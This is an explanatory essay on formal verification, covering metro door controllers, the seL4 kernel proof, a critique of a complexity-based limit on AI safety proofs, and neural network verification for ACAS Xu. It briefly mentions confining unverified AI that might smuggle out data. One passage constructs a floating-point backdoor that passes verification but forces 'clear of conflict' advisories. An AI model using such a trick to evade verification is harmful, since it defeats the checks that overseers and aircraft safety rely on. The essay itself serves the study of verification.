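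*Safe and Reliable Metro Platform Screen Doors Control/Command Systems* (Lecomte, 2008) describes ClearSy's use of the B method, in which engineers develop a program together with its proof. They start with an abstract model made up of variables, operations that change them, and an invariant. They then add detail in stages until the model is concrete enough to translate into code. At each stage, a tool generates small theorems called proof obligations. Proving them all establishes that every operation preserves the invariant and that the detailed model does not contradict the abstract one. For example, if the invariant were "the platform doors are open only while a train is standing there", one obligation would be to prove that the operation that opens the doors can occur only when a train is there.

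ClearSy proved that the COPPILOT design could not create forbidden connections between the train and the platform, or between the train and the track, assuming that the sensors behave normally. The models had 3,500 lines and produced about 1,000 proof obligations. The software proved 90% of them automatically, and the engineers proved the rest in two days with its help. Larger programs take far more work to prove, as the next section describes.

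That is a large assumption, because the sensors were ordinary commercial radar, infrared and laser devices. Pouzancre (2006), in *Approche formelle pour la réalisation d’un système sécuritaire de contrôle commande*, notes that ClearSy did not assume they were safe. Its designers combined several types of sensor and had the controller check for the right sequence of signals. In a 300-page safety case, a separate team estimated how often various disturbances would occur and calculated how often they would cause the system to fail dangerously.

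The target for COPPILOT was safety integrity level 3 (SIL3). *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) defines a safety integrity level as a target probability of dangerous failure for a particular safety function. Pouzancre gives COPPILOT's target as less than one dangerous event in ten million hours and names wrongful opening as the main risk.

During an eight-month trial, the controller handled about 96,000 trains, and ClearSy observed no fault. Lecomte reports that the trial confirmed the assumptions in the safety case. ClearSy also set a target for usefulness: the doors should open at least 9,999 times out of 10,000 when a train has stopped and is opening its own doors. After some initial tuning, no passenger got stuck in a train.

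The trial alone could not show that the system met the SIL3 target. Three platforms over eight months give at most about 17,500 hours of operation. If there were no failures, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about one in 5,800 hours. Direct evidence for a rate of one in ten million hours would take about 30 million hours without a failure, or more than 1,100 years on the same three platforms. The figure therefore depends on the calculation in the safety case. Individual disturbances are frequent enough to measure, but the calculation also needs a correct argument about how they combine.

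The controller also ran a translation of the proven program rather than the program itself. It was a Siemens industrial computer whose safety certificate required engineers to enter programs through its own graphical editor, so they translated the proven program into the Siemens language and typed it in by hand. Nobody had verified the translator, so their colleagues had to compare the two versions. Lecomte and colleagues later wrote that these reviews mostly cancelled out the benefit of the proof. Still, according to Pouzancre, nobody found a software fault even during testing, and the only two changes came from constraints in the wider system. All these accounts come from the company that sells the controller, though the French authorities approved the controller.

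### What hardware adds to the proof

ClearSy later built its own hardware, the CLEARSY Safety Platform, to avoid the manual step. Two different compilers translate the proven program into two versions of machine code. Each of two processors runs both versions, and the board compares the results. If they differ, it switches off all its outputs. An output can be on only while both processors are running, because one supplies the power and the other the command. Lecomte and colleagues state that none of the development tools has been proven correct, and the comparison is there to catch errors the tools introduce.

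The safety case puts the failure rate of each processor at one in 100,000 hours. The processors check each other at least every 50 milliseconds. If their failures were independent, both would fail within the same 50 milliseconds only about three times in 10¹⁵ hours. The safety case treats identical simultaneous failures as negligible once shared causes have been ruled out. But all four copies of the program come from the same model and use the same inputs, so comparing them cannot reveal a wrong specification or a sensor that gives both processors wrong readings.

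Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020) write in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* that software alone cannot achieve SIL4, the highest level, even with a proof, because the hardware can fail. Railway signalling in the United Kingdom similarly handles software and hardware separately. According to *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (2021), the SafeCap tool verifies how the signalling program computes its responses, while safety cases cover the hardware and the wiring to the track.

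A certificate can also cover only one type of failure. *The Bourgeois Gentleman, Engineering and Formal Methods* (2020) reports that in 2018 a certification body approved ClearSy's platform-door system in São Paulo at SIL3 for the failure of doors opening at the wrong time. That rating does not cover a passenger trapped between the platform door and the train.

### Shop doors, standards and injuries

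EN 16005, the European standard for powered pedestrian doors, covers sliding, swinging and revolving doors such as those in shops, but not platform doors. The current edition, CEN's *Power operated pedestrian doorsets* (2023, amended in 2024), lists hazards that include crushing, impact, electric shock and an unsafe restart after a power cut. It sets separate requirements for doors on escape routes, where a door that stays shut is dangerous. Verification includes measuring the force of a moving door and testing durability at normal and extreme temperatures.

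For control systems, EN 16005 refers to ISO 13849-1, which grades their safety-related parts from a to e, with e the strictest. The grade depends partly on the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) quotes a Siemens example of a controller for an emergency-stop circuit. The processor contributes 2 dangerous failures per billion hours, the input module 1 and the output module 2. The total of 5 corresponds to one failure in about 23,000 years, and the controller reaches grade e.

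Such a figure describes how often the components break, not whether the program is correct. The failure rate would be the same if the hardware ran a program that opened the door whenever a person stood behind it. The eight-cell proof would reveal that error immediately, but it cannot show how long a pad will last.

In *The Evolution of Automatic Door Sensors*, Panish describes how automatic doors injure people. He is an American expert witness who reports having worked on more than 2,500 cases since 2000. Because these are legal cases, they show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

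Many of the failures he describes would make the proof's assumptions false. Sun, snow and shopping carts wear down pressure mats until they no longer detect people reliably. If both pads in Sipser's example failed to detect a customer in an open doorway, the reading would be "neither" and the door would follow its table and close on the customer. Early motion sensors could miss someone in dark clothes against a dark carpet.

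Other failures were in the design, and an attempted proof would have found them. Some swinging doors had no sensor for people in the doorway and closed after a set time, so they could hit anyone who walked slowly. Nobody could prove that such a door never closes on a person, because its controller has no input showing whether anyone is there. Panish also blames motor controllers that behaved inconsistently for years. Verification might have caught errors in their programs, but not the corrupted software or electrical noise he also mentions.

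Inspection is the main protection against worn or misaligned sensors. The door's owner is supposed to test it every day by walking up to it, standing still on the threshold and walking through, then repeating this from the other side. The door must not close on a motionless person for 30 seconds, up from 10 in earlier standards. Panish writes that some owners skip the professional inspections that should supplement these tests.

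Since June 2017, new doors in the United States have also had to monitor their own sensors and stop operating if the sensors fail, though owners don't have to upgrade older doors. These new doors check the assumption that their sensors work, which people previously had to check each morning. But the monitoring can fail too, and Panish says people must still test the door every day by walking through it.

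## An operating-system kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware. It divides memory among programs, passes messages between them and decides which one runs next, so an error in the kernel can undermine every other program on the computer. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that includes only the services that need this access. Everything else, including most of the software that operates devices, runs outside it as ordinary programs.

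In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code does what its specification requires. To their knowledge, this was the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel. The table summarises what the proof required.

| Part of the project | Size | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel design and code | 8,700 lines of C, 600 of assembler | 2.2 person-years |
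| Proof specific to seL4 | 165,000 lines | 11 person-years |
| Proof tools, libraries and generated proofs | about 35,000 lines | 9 person-years |

People often quote 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years as the effort needed to verify seL4. Gernot Heiser, one of its designers, objects in his blog post *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) that these totals include generated proofs and libraries that other projects can reuse. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the whole proof would make a stack of paper half a metre high.

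The proof of the platform-door controller in Paris took far less work. The controller's models had 3,500 lines, and ClearSy's engineers needed only two days for the proofs that their software could not find. seL4 is about two and a half times as long, but its proof took thousands of working days, so length alone can't explain the difference.

### What the theorem states

The proof relates three descriptions of the kernel. An abstract specification describes what each operation does. An executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The third description is the C code, which is compiled to run on the computer. For example, the abstract specification allows the scheduler to pick any program that is ready to run. The executable specification requires it to search a set of queues in order of priority, and the C code implements this search with pointers.

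Each description must refine the one above it, which means that it can do only what the description above permits. To prove refinement, one defines a relation R that pairs each concrete state s with the abstract states σ that it can represent. One then shows, for every possible step:

If R(s, σ) holds and the concrete system can go from s to s′, then the abstract system can go from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds.

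The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code never does anything the abstract specification forbids.

The proof also shows that the kernel never crashes, never follows a null pointer and always finishes a request. The model lets user programs do anything to the memory they can access, so the result covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones.

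A specification can still permit something its writers did not want. The team therefore proved further properties of the abstract specification, such as integrity, which means that no program can change data without authorisation. Because of the refinement proof, these properties also hold for the code. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports a total of 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications after this work. It also reports that the security proofs took much less effort than the original proof, because the team could reason about the abstract specification, which is simpler than the code.

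### Invariants in place of states

Nobody could verify seL4 by checking its states one by one. A computer with 128 megabytes of memory has about a billion bits, so its memory has about 2 to the power of a billion possible contents. An invariant makes it unnecessary to check each state, as it did for the program that counts in twos.

The amount of work then depends on how many operations there are and how complex the invariant is. For the counting program, one line was enough. In a kernel, engineers usually can't prove that every step preserves the property they care about, because the property is too weak on its own. They have to strengthen it with facts about how the kernel keeps its records.

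The deletion of objects in seL4 is a good example. Before the kernel reuses a block of memory, it must make sure that nothing still refers to an object in the block. Searching the whole memory would be slow. Instead, the kernel keeps a tree of capabilities, which are tokens that authorise the use of an object or a block, and checks whether the block's capability has any children. This one comparison is sufficient because of several invariants, which in simplified form are:

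- If an object contains references to other objects, a capability for it exists somewhere.
- Every capability for an object in the block is a descendant of the block's capability.
- If one object refers to another, the other contains a reference that leads back to it.

If the block's capability has no children, there are no capabilities for objects in the block, so those objects contain no references. Any object referred to from elsewhere must contain a reference leading back, so nothing refers to these objects and the kernel can safely reuse the memory.

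Every operation in the kernel must preserve these three invariants, not only the one that deletes objects. The team proved more than 150 invariants in all. The step from the abstract to the executable specification took 8 of the 11 person-years, and 80% of that effort went into invariants.

### Compiler, boot code and rowhammer

In 2009 the proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were all correct. By 2014 an automatic tool could prove that the compiled program matched the C code, so the team no longer had to trust the compiler. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions. The proof still doesn't cover about 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of boot code. It also assumes that devices that write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel. The proof of confidentiality assumes that the hardware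 model includes every channel through which information can leak, but the developers say the model does not, and secrets may still leak through how long an operation takes.

The assumption about hardware includes the idea that memory changes only when something writes to it, which seems too obvious to state. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the rowhammer attack as a counterexample. Suppose a program may write to memory cells 1 and 3 but not to cell 2 between them. By changing cells 1 and 3 rapidly, the program can disturb cell 2 electromagnetically and change its contents without writing to it.

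This could defeat seL4's protection. The tables that determine which memory each program may use are themselves in memory, and a change in the wrong place could give a program access to the kernel. The kernel would have carried out every operation correctly, and the theorem would still be true, because it does not cover computers whose memory behaves this way.

seL4's developers point out that their proof does not apply if a cosmic ray changes the memory. Rowhammer is worse in one respect. Cosmic rays strike at random, so engineers can estimate how often they cause an error, as they do for worn-out components in a door controller. An attacker can repeat rowhammer until it succeeds, so an average failure rate gives little reassurance. Engineers have to change the hardware, or keep untrusted programs away from the cells next to sensitive data.

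The web page uses rowhammer to argue that nobody should expect a proof about how a superintelligence will behave in the real world. Rowhammer does show that a proof cannot rule out a physical effect missing from its model, but the proof of seL4 was still useful. Before work on verifying the C code began in earnest, student projects and an adaptation to another processor had uncovered 16 defects. Verification found another 144, many of them simple mistakes that could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole.

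Deliberate attacks also provide some evidence. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) describes an unmanned helicopter whose mission computer used seL4 to separate critical software from a copy of Linux. Professional attackers received full control of Linux but could not break out of it or affect the rest of the system. The same attackers had succeeded against earlier versions of the programme's test vehicles. This doesn't prove that the system is secure, as the paper acknowledges, but it suggests that the assumptions were realistic.

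In that helicopter, seL4 confines Linux, which is much larger and has not been verified. The proof still holds because it allows for any behaviour by the programs that the kernel confines. AI developers also need to confine systems they have not verified. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked formal verification of security properties, including mechanisms that prevent an AI from smuggling out data, ninth among the most important areas of work.

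### How the cost grows

A proof's length depends heavily on what it proves. Heiser illustrates this with a routine that sorts a list of numbers. If the specification requires only that the result be in ascending order and as long as the original list, a routine that ignores the numbers in the list and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass. Requiring every number in the result to come from the original list would still allow a routine to turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. A full specification must also require each number to occur as often as it did in the original. The same correct sorting code meets all three specifications, but the proof gets longer each time.

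Matichuk, Murray and colleagues measured this effect in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (2015). They examined 15,018 lemmas, the smaller theorems that make up a large proof, from seL4 and two other big software projects. They measured the size of a lemma's statement by the number of different definitions in it. Within each project, proof length grew roughly with the square of that size, so a statement with twice as many definitions needed a proof about four times as long.

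The 2017 paper by Klein and colleagues qualifies this pattern in several ways. For statements of the same size, proof length varied widely between projects. In most projects, the pattern was much weaker unless the researchers ignored definitions that the proof never used, and nobody can be certain which those are until the proof is finished. Other researchers examined about 200 articles in a public archive of proofs and found that the pattern fitted only about 50 of them well, although software proofs were prominent among those. No formula can predict how much work every proof will take, since somebody could write a program whose correctness depends on a famous mathematical problem.

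seL4's specification and its code are roughly proportional in size, and so are the length of a proof and the work it takes. The paper therefore suggests, tentatively, that the total effort grows with the square of the specification. If this held for larger systems, a kernel with a specification ten times as long as seL4's would take 100 times the effort, or about 1,100 person-years. That would be extremely expensive, but not impossible.

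Heiser finds it intuitive that proof effort grows with the square of a system's size, because the work of proving an invariant depends on how much data it involves and how much code could change that data, and both grow with the system. Effort would grow more slowly if engineers could divide the system into independent parts. Ten separate modules of seL4's size would take about 110 person-years, plus the work of proving that they fit together, instead of 1,100 for a single system ten times the size. But Heiser doubts that anyone could divide seL4 itself this way, because almost everything in it is connected to everything else.

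The work needed to update the proof after changes to seL4 shows the same thing. Adding a system call that combined a few existing ones took less than a week of proof work. Another change, which let the kernel create single-use permissions to reply to a message, affected less than 5% of the code but broke invariants throughout the kernel. Repairing the proof took about a year.

### Designing a kernel for proof

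Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who advocates provably safe AI, argues that the halting problem is no obstacle to verification because engineers don't need to verify arbitrary software; they can design their own to be verifiable. CSER made much the same argument about superintelligence, and seL4 shows what designing for verification involves in practice.

seL4's designers avoided anything that would have made the proof much harder, as long as performance did not suffer too much. Interrupts are a typical problem. Suppose the kernel is between two instructions, A and B, when a device demands attention. If the kernel responds at once, the engineers must prove that A leaves everything in a suitable state for the code that handles the device, and that this code leaves everything as B needs it. If interrupts can happen anywhere, they have to prove this everywhere. seL4 instead runs with interrupts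 mostly switched off and checks for waiting ones at a few chosen points. The 2009 proof also covered only computers with a single processor, because programs that run in parallel are much harder to reason about.

The designers gave up some features of C as well, including jumps to arbitrary places in a function and pointers to local variables. They first wrote the kernel in Haskell, a language easier to translate into logic, then rewrote it by hand in C. Klein and colleagues estimate that writing the Haskell version first saved money, even without counting its benefit to the proof.

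These restrictions did not make the kernel slow. Sending a message from one program to another took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for hand-written assembly code in a similar kernel. The proof did not cover this fast version in 2009, but it did by 2014.

Omohundro's reply applies to new software but is much less helpful for the large systems people already use, whose developers never planned for a proof. It also works only if somebody can write the specification. seL4's specification describes only the kernel's own behaviour. Proving that a program never damages any other computer on the internet would require a description of all those computers, including their undiscovered faults.

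### Proofs written by AI

By 2026 language models could do part of this work. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports that the model AutoReal-Prover proved 341 of 660 theorems (51.67%) from all ten categories of the seL4 proof. Earlier attempts on seL4 had reached 27.06%. The model also proved 53.88% of 451 theorems from three other security-related projects.

Other models do better on benchmark problems. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 423 specifications. For each one, the model had to write a program and prove in Lean that the program was correct. It worked in a continuous loop and could search a library of existing mathematics. With at most 50 model calls per specification, it solved 95.0%. Yao concludes that researchers now need harder problems, taken from modern code.

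Neither result is a new proof of a whole kernel. In the seL4 tests, engineers had already worked out which theorems to prove, and finding the right invariants had been a large part of the original effort. In April 2025 Heiser saw almost no chance that automatic provers would soon verify anything as complex as seL4, but he was writing about solvers that search for a proof by fixed methods. A language model can also suggest invariants.

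The length of a proof matters less when a model can write it. The seL4 proofs totaled over 600,000 lines in 2017, but a person does not have to read a proof that a computer has checked. Someone still has to read the specification, and seL4's abstract specification has 4,900 lines.

### Kolmogorov complexity and Chaitin's theorem

So far complexity has only made proofs more expensive. Hasan claims that it also rules some out, whatever the budget. His argument relies on a measure called Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

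K(x) = min{|q| : U(q) = x}

Here U is a fixed universal computer, q is a program for it, and |q| is the program's length in bits. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million, since there is usually no shorter way to describe it than to list the tosses. This is because there are fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than n bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself.

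Gregory Chaitin published a theorem about this measure in 1974. Nearly all long strings are complex, but any mathematical theory can prove a particular string's complexity only up to a certain limit. More exactly, if a theory proves only true statements and a program can list its proofs, then there is some number c such that the theory never proves "K(x) > n" for any string x and any n above c.

To see why, suppose a theory could prove such statements for a very large n, say a billion. We could write a program that searches the theory's proofs until it finds one showing that some string has a complexity above a billion, and then prints that string. The program needs a description of the theory, a search routine and the number n, which takes only about 30 bits to write down. If the program is 10,000 bits long, it is a 10,000-bit description of a string whose complexity is supposedly over a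 billion, which is a contradiction.

### Hasan's corollary

Hasan applies this to safety by combining an input, an AI system's output and a policy into a single string x, and writing P(x) for "the output complies with the policy". He assumes that, for infinitely many lengths, at least a fixed fraction of the strings of that length comply. Some complex strings must then comply, because there are too few simple ones to make up that fraction.

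His theorem is that, for all sufficiently large n, a sound theory cannot prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n.

The proof uses the same search as the proof of Chaitin's theorem. Hasan draws the corollary that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases whose complexity exceeds a given bound.

The theorem is correct, but the corollary does not follow from it. A proof of "x complies and x is complex" would also prove "x is complex", and Chaitin had already shown that this cannot be proved above the limit. That argument does not depend on the policy, and the theorem does not rule out a proof that x complies.

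A trivial policy refutes the corollary. Let a string x comply if its length is even. Every string of even length complies, which satisfies Hasan's assumption about the fraction of compliant strings. Many of these strings are extremely complex, but we can prove that any one of them complies by counting its bits. For a more realistic example, suppose a car receives a camera image full of random noise and chooses a speed of 40 km/h, and the policy is never to exceed 50 km/h. The case may have a complexity of millions of bits, but we can prove compliance by comparing 40 with 50.

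The same is true of any policy that an algorithm can decide for a single case, because the record of the algorithm's calculation is a proof. A rule about minimum stopping distance, one of Hasan's examples, qualifies if the policy states how to calculate the distance.

The corollary does hold for some policies, such as the rule that a program must never harm anyone. No procedure can list all the programs that comply with this rule, so any sound theory fails to certify infinitely many of them. Only finitely many strings have a complexity below a given bound, so some of the uncertified programs must lie above it. But this result follows from undecidability and has little to do with complexity. The program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC is short, and ZFC cannot certify it either.

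Hasan recommends that each case carry its own proof. This would not help with a case where his corollary applied, because there would be no proof for the verifier to accept. It is still good advice, but for a different reason, which is that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it.

### Short programs with enormous proofs

A weaker claim about complexity is true. No computable function of a program's length gives an upper limit on the length of its shortest safety proof. This holds even for programs that do have a proof. Suppose somebody proposes such a limit, f, so that every provably safe program of n bits has a proof of at most f(n) characters. We can then write the following program, D, which contains a copy of its own text (a standard programming trick):

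```
compute N = f(length of D)
for each possible proof of at most N characters:
    if it proves that D never harms humans, harm humans
stop
```

If D found a proof of its own safety within the length f allows, it would harm humans, and the theory would have proved something false. A sound theory therefore contains no such proof, and D stops without harming anyone. A complete record of its run is a proof that D is safe, but every such proof is longer than f allows, so the proposed limit was wrong.

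If f(n) is 2ⁿ and D has 10,000 bits, the shortest proof that D is safe has more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ characters, which no computer could store. So a short program can be provably safe in principle and still be impossible to verify in practice. But we wrote D to defeat the theory, and engineers have no reason to build anything like it.

Large programs can also need long proofs for a more ordinary reason. A controller might look up its motor commands in a table of a billion unrelated entries, under a specification that no command may exceed 100. A checker has to look at every entry, because any entry it skipped might be 101. This is tedious but not difficult, and a computer can make a billion comparisons in seconds. Checking a rule about how each entry relates to every other would take far more work, since a billion entries form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs.

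Regularity can keep a proof short however large the table is. If a formula generates the entries, a proof about the formula covers all of them. Even if the entries are random, the controller may store each one in six bits, which cannot represent a number above 63. The table then has enormous Kolmogorov complexity, but proving that no entry exceeds 63 takes one line, because the proof relies only on the format, which is the same for every entry.

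How easy a program is to verify depends more on how regular its structure is than on its size. A program of a million lines may be easy to verify if it consists of independent parts that repeat a few patterns. seL4 has fewer than 10,000 lines, but its proof took 11 person-years because so many of its parts depend on one another.

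## A neural network for aircraft collision avoidance

seL4's designers chose its structure with a proof in mind. Nobody designs the inside of a neural network that way. A training procedure adjusts thousands of numerical weights until the outputs are good enough, and people usually can't tell what any single weight is for. Researchers have still proved properties of particular networks. The best-known examples are the networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

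ACAS Xu advises an aircraft whether to turn when another aircraft, called the intruder, comes near. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers therefore trained 45 small networks to approximate the table in less than three megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested a new verification method on prototypes of these networks.

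Each network takes five numbers as input: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values). Each network outputs a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn either way at 3 degrees per second. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

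Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But a network's inputs vary continuously, so a wrong advisory could still occur between two tested points.

### Two linear cases for each unit

Each network contains 300 rectified linear units, or ReLUs, in six layers. A unit computes a weighted sum z of the previous layer's outputs and outputs max(0, z). If z is positive, the unit is active and outputs z, and if z is negative, the unit is inactive and outputs 0. The output is a linear function of z in both cases. Once we fix which units are active and which are inactive, the network is a linear function, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, can check whether any input that produces this combination violates a property.

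The difficulty is that 300 units with two cases each have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The door controller, with its 300 yes-or-no variables, had the same number of states.

A network with two units is small enough to verify by hand. It has one input x and computes

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = a + b.

Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. There are four combinations:

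- If a is active and b is inactive, x is at least 0 and y = x, which is at most 1.
- If a is inactive and b is active, x is at most 0 and y = −x, which is at most 1.
- If both are active, x must be 0, so y = 0.
- If both are inactive, x must again be 0, so y = 0.

The network therefore meets the specification for all of the infinitely many inputs. Half of the combinations occur only at a single point. In an ACAS Xu network, almost none of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations occur, because five inputs can't vary in enough ways to produce them.

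Reluplex, the algorithm that Katz and colleagues introduced, skips most combinations by putting off the choice between the two cases. It searches for a violation, and during the search it lets a unit's input and output disagree for a while and repairs them later. For example, suppose we ask whether y can reach 0.5 when x is between 0 and 1. The search starts with every value at 0 and raises y to 0.5. Now y no longer equals a + b, so it raises a to 0.5. Now a no longer equals max(0, x), so it raises x to 0.5. Since b = max(0, −0.5) = 0, everything agrees, and the search has found an answer without considering any case separately. (Katz and colleagues use the same example and describe the output as always identical to the input. Their equations give the absolute value, which is the same thing only if x is not negative.)

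If a unit's input and output are still inconsistent after five repairs, Reluplex splits the problem into the unit's two cases. It also tracks each value's range. If x is between 0.2 and 1, for instance, −x is always negative, so b must be inactive and needs no split. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the units often settled all the others. When a contradiction rules out the case chosen at an earlier split, the algorithm goes straight back to that split.

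### What Reluplex found

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. The times are totals for the networks on which the check finished.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Holds for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Holds for 1, fails for 35 | 23 hours |
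| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Holds for all | 8 hours |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Holds for all | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Holds | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Holds | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
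| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Fails | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder near, previous advisory "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Holds | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Holds | 5.5 hours |

These times are long, but the search was tiny compared with 2³⁰⁰. The 41 completed checks of property 1 needed about 1.5 million splits altogether. On eight simpler questions, with a limit of four hours each, none of the general-purpose solvers tested answered more than three. Reluplex answered all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

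The failure of property 8 reflected a real error in the network. Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table, confirming a discrepancy already seen in simulations, and the researchers expected retraining to fix it. Property 2 failed because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory. The researchers decided that this was acceptable, so in that case the specification was wrong. Correcting a specification after a failed proof is sensible, but somebody then has to justify the correction, because otherwise any network could pass.

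They also tested whether the networks were δ-robust at particular inputs, meaning that changing each number in the input by at most δ never changes the advisory. At one of five test points, Reluplex found a change of at most 0.05 that altered the advisory and showed that no change of at most 0.025 did. The researchers could prove robustness for all inputs at once only on small networks, because the proof compares two copies of the network, which doubles the number of units.

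### Verification in 2025 and 2026

Verification tools have since improved on these results. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three of the seven competing tools settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks within 116 seconds each, including the five on which Reluplex had run out of time. Faster hardware explains part of the improvement, although one of the three tools ran without a graphics processor.

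The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. The failures do not amount to 47 new dangers, because Reluplex had already found 36 failures and the competition applied some properties to networks that the original researchers had deliberately left out.

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, relies on linear bounds, which we can try on the two-unit network. For x between −1 and 1, the graph of max(0, x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, so a ≤ (x + 1)/2. Similarly, b ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these gives

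y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1,

which proves the specification without any splits. In a larger network such bounds are usually too loose at first, so the tool splits some units or divides the range of inputs and calculates tighter bounds for each part. A graphics processor can calculate many of these bounds at once.

The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 questions about it, which concerned small changes to an image, some to a single pixel and others to all 150,528 values. Yet α,β-CROWN settled only 125 of 200 questions about two image-processing transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. The organisers had removed the easy questions from the transformer test, so the comparison is not entirely fair, but it does show that a network's size is a poor guide to how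 hard it is to verify.

Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. One set of problems came from a program that makes a network harder to verify without changing the function it computes, by making units switch between their two cases more often. The set also included some of the original networks, and the best tool solved 171 of its about 220 problems.

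Robustness was the most common property the tools checked. They also checked whether a network's estimate of how long an aircraft part will last moves in the right direction as the readings change, and whether a power-grid network's plans overload a transmission line. Some questions were about small models that classify sentences.

ACAS Xu is easier to specify than most of these systems because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. An engineer can write "the intruder is straight ahead" as an inequality. Nobody can do this for the pixels of a camera image, so researchers usually prove only that a network treats a given photograph and images very close to it the same way. Researchers took another approach with a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera. They attached a second network that draws the camera's view from the aircraft's position and heading, and verified the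 two together. This let them state the property in terms of position, but the proof covers only views that the second network can draw.

The tools also made mistakes. The team behind α,β-CROWN designed a set of 50 problems to catch faulty verifiers, with a hidden violation in each problem. One rival tool reported that the property held in 12 of them and another in 18, and the competition's scoring counted those answers as correct. Kaulen and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, so that people would need to trust only the checker.

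### Real numbers and computer numbers

The competition's organisers also ran into a problem they had not seen in earlier years. Some inputs violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded differently.

Most verifiers treat a network's values as real numbers, but computers store only a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, numbers near 100 million are eight apart, so adding 1 to 100 million changes nothing. Thus (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. The order of additions can therefore change the result, and parallel processors do not always add in the same order.

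*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) shows that such errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee and describes how to construct images that exploit them. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) adds that a verifier cannot solve the problem by calculating more precisely, because it would still be verifying the theoretical network and not the one that runs on the aircraft or car. An attacker could design a network that misbehaves only on certain computers.

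A crude version of this attack is easy to construct. Suppose somebody adds a few units to an ACAS Xu network that compute

t = max(0, 1 − ((10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸))

and then subtracts a huge multiple of t from the score for "clear of conflict". In real arithmetic t is 0, so everything proved about the original network remains true. On a 32-bit computer that adds in the order shown, t is 1, and the network advises "clear of conflict" whatever the intruder does.

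Without an attacker, rounding errors are usually tiny, and a proof can allow for them. If the proof shows that the wrong advisory loses by more than the largest possible rounding error, its conclusion also holds for the network as it runs on a computer. Verifiers can also model the computer's arithmetic exactly, or developers can avoid the problem by using networks that calculate with whole numbers. Research on this continues, for example in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

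Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. It checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this does not guarantee soundness, so the entries marked "holds" in the table were very strong evidence rather than proofs. Three later tools agreed on all 186 questions, which makes an error less likely.

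### From the network to the aircraft

Even a perfect proof about the network would not show that the aircraft avoids a collision. Property 3, for example, covers intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead, with each aircraft flying towards the other at more than 950 feet per second. At those speeds they would meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn begun at once would move the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. The property rules out an absurd advisory, but by then no turn would help much, so the aircraft's safety depends on the advisories it received earlier.

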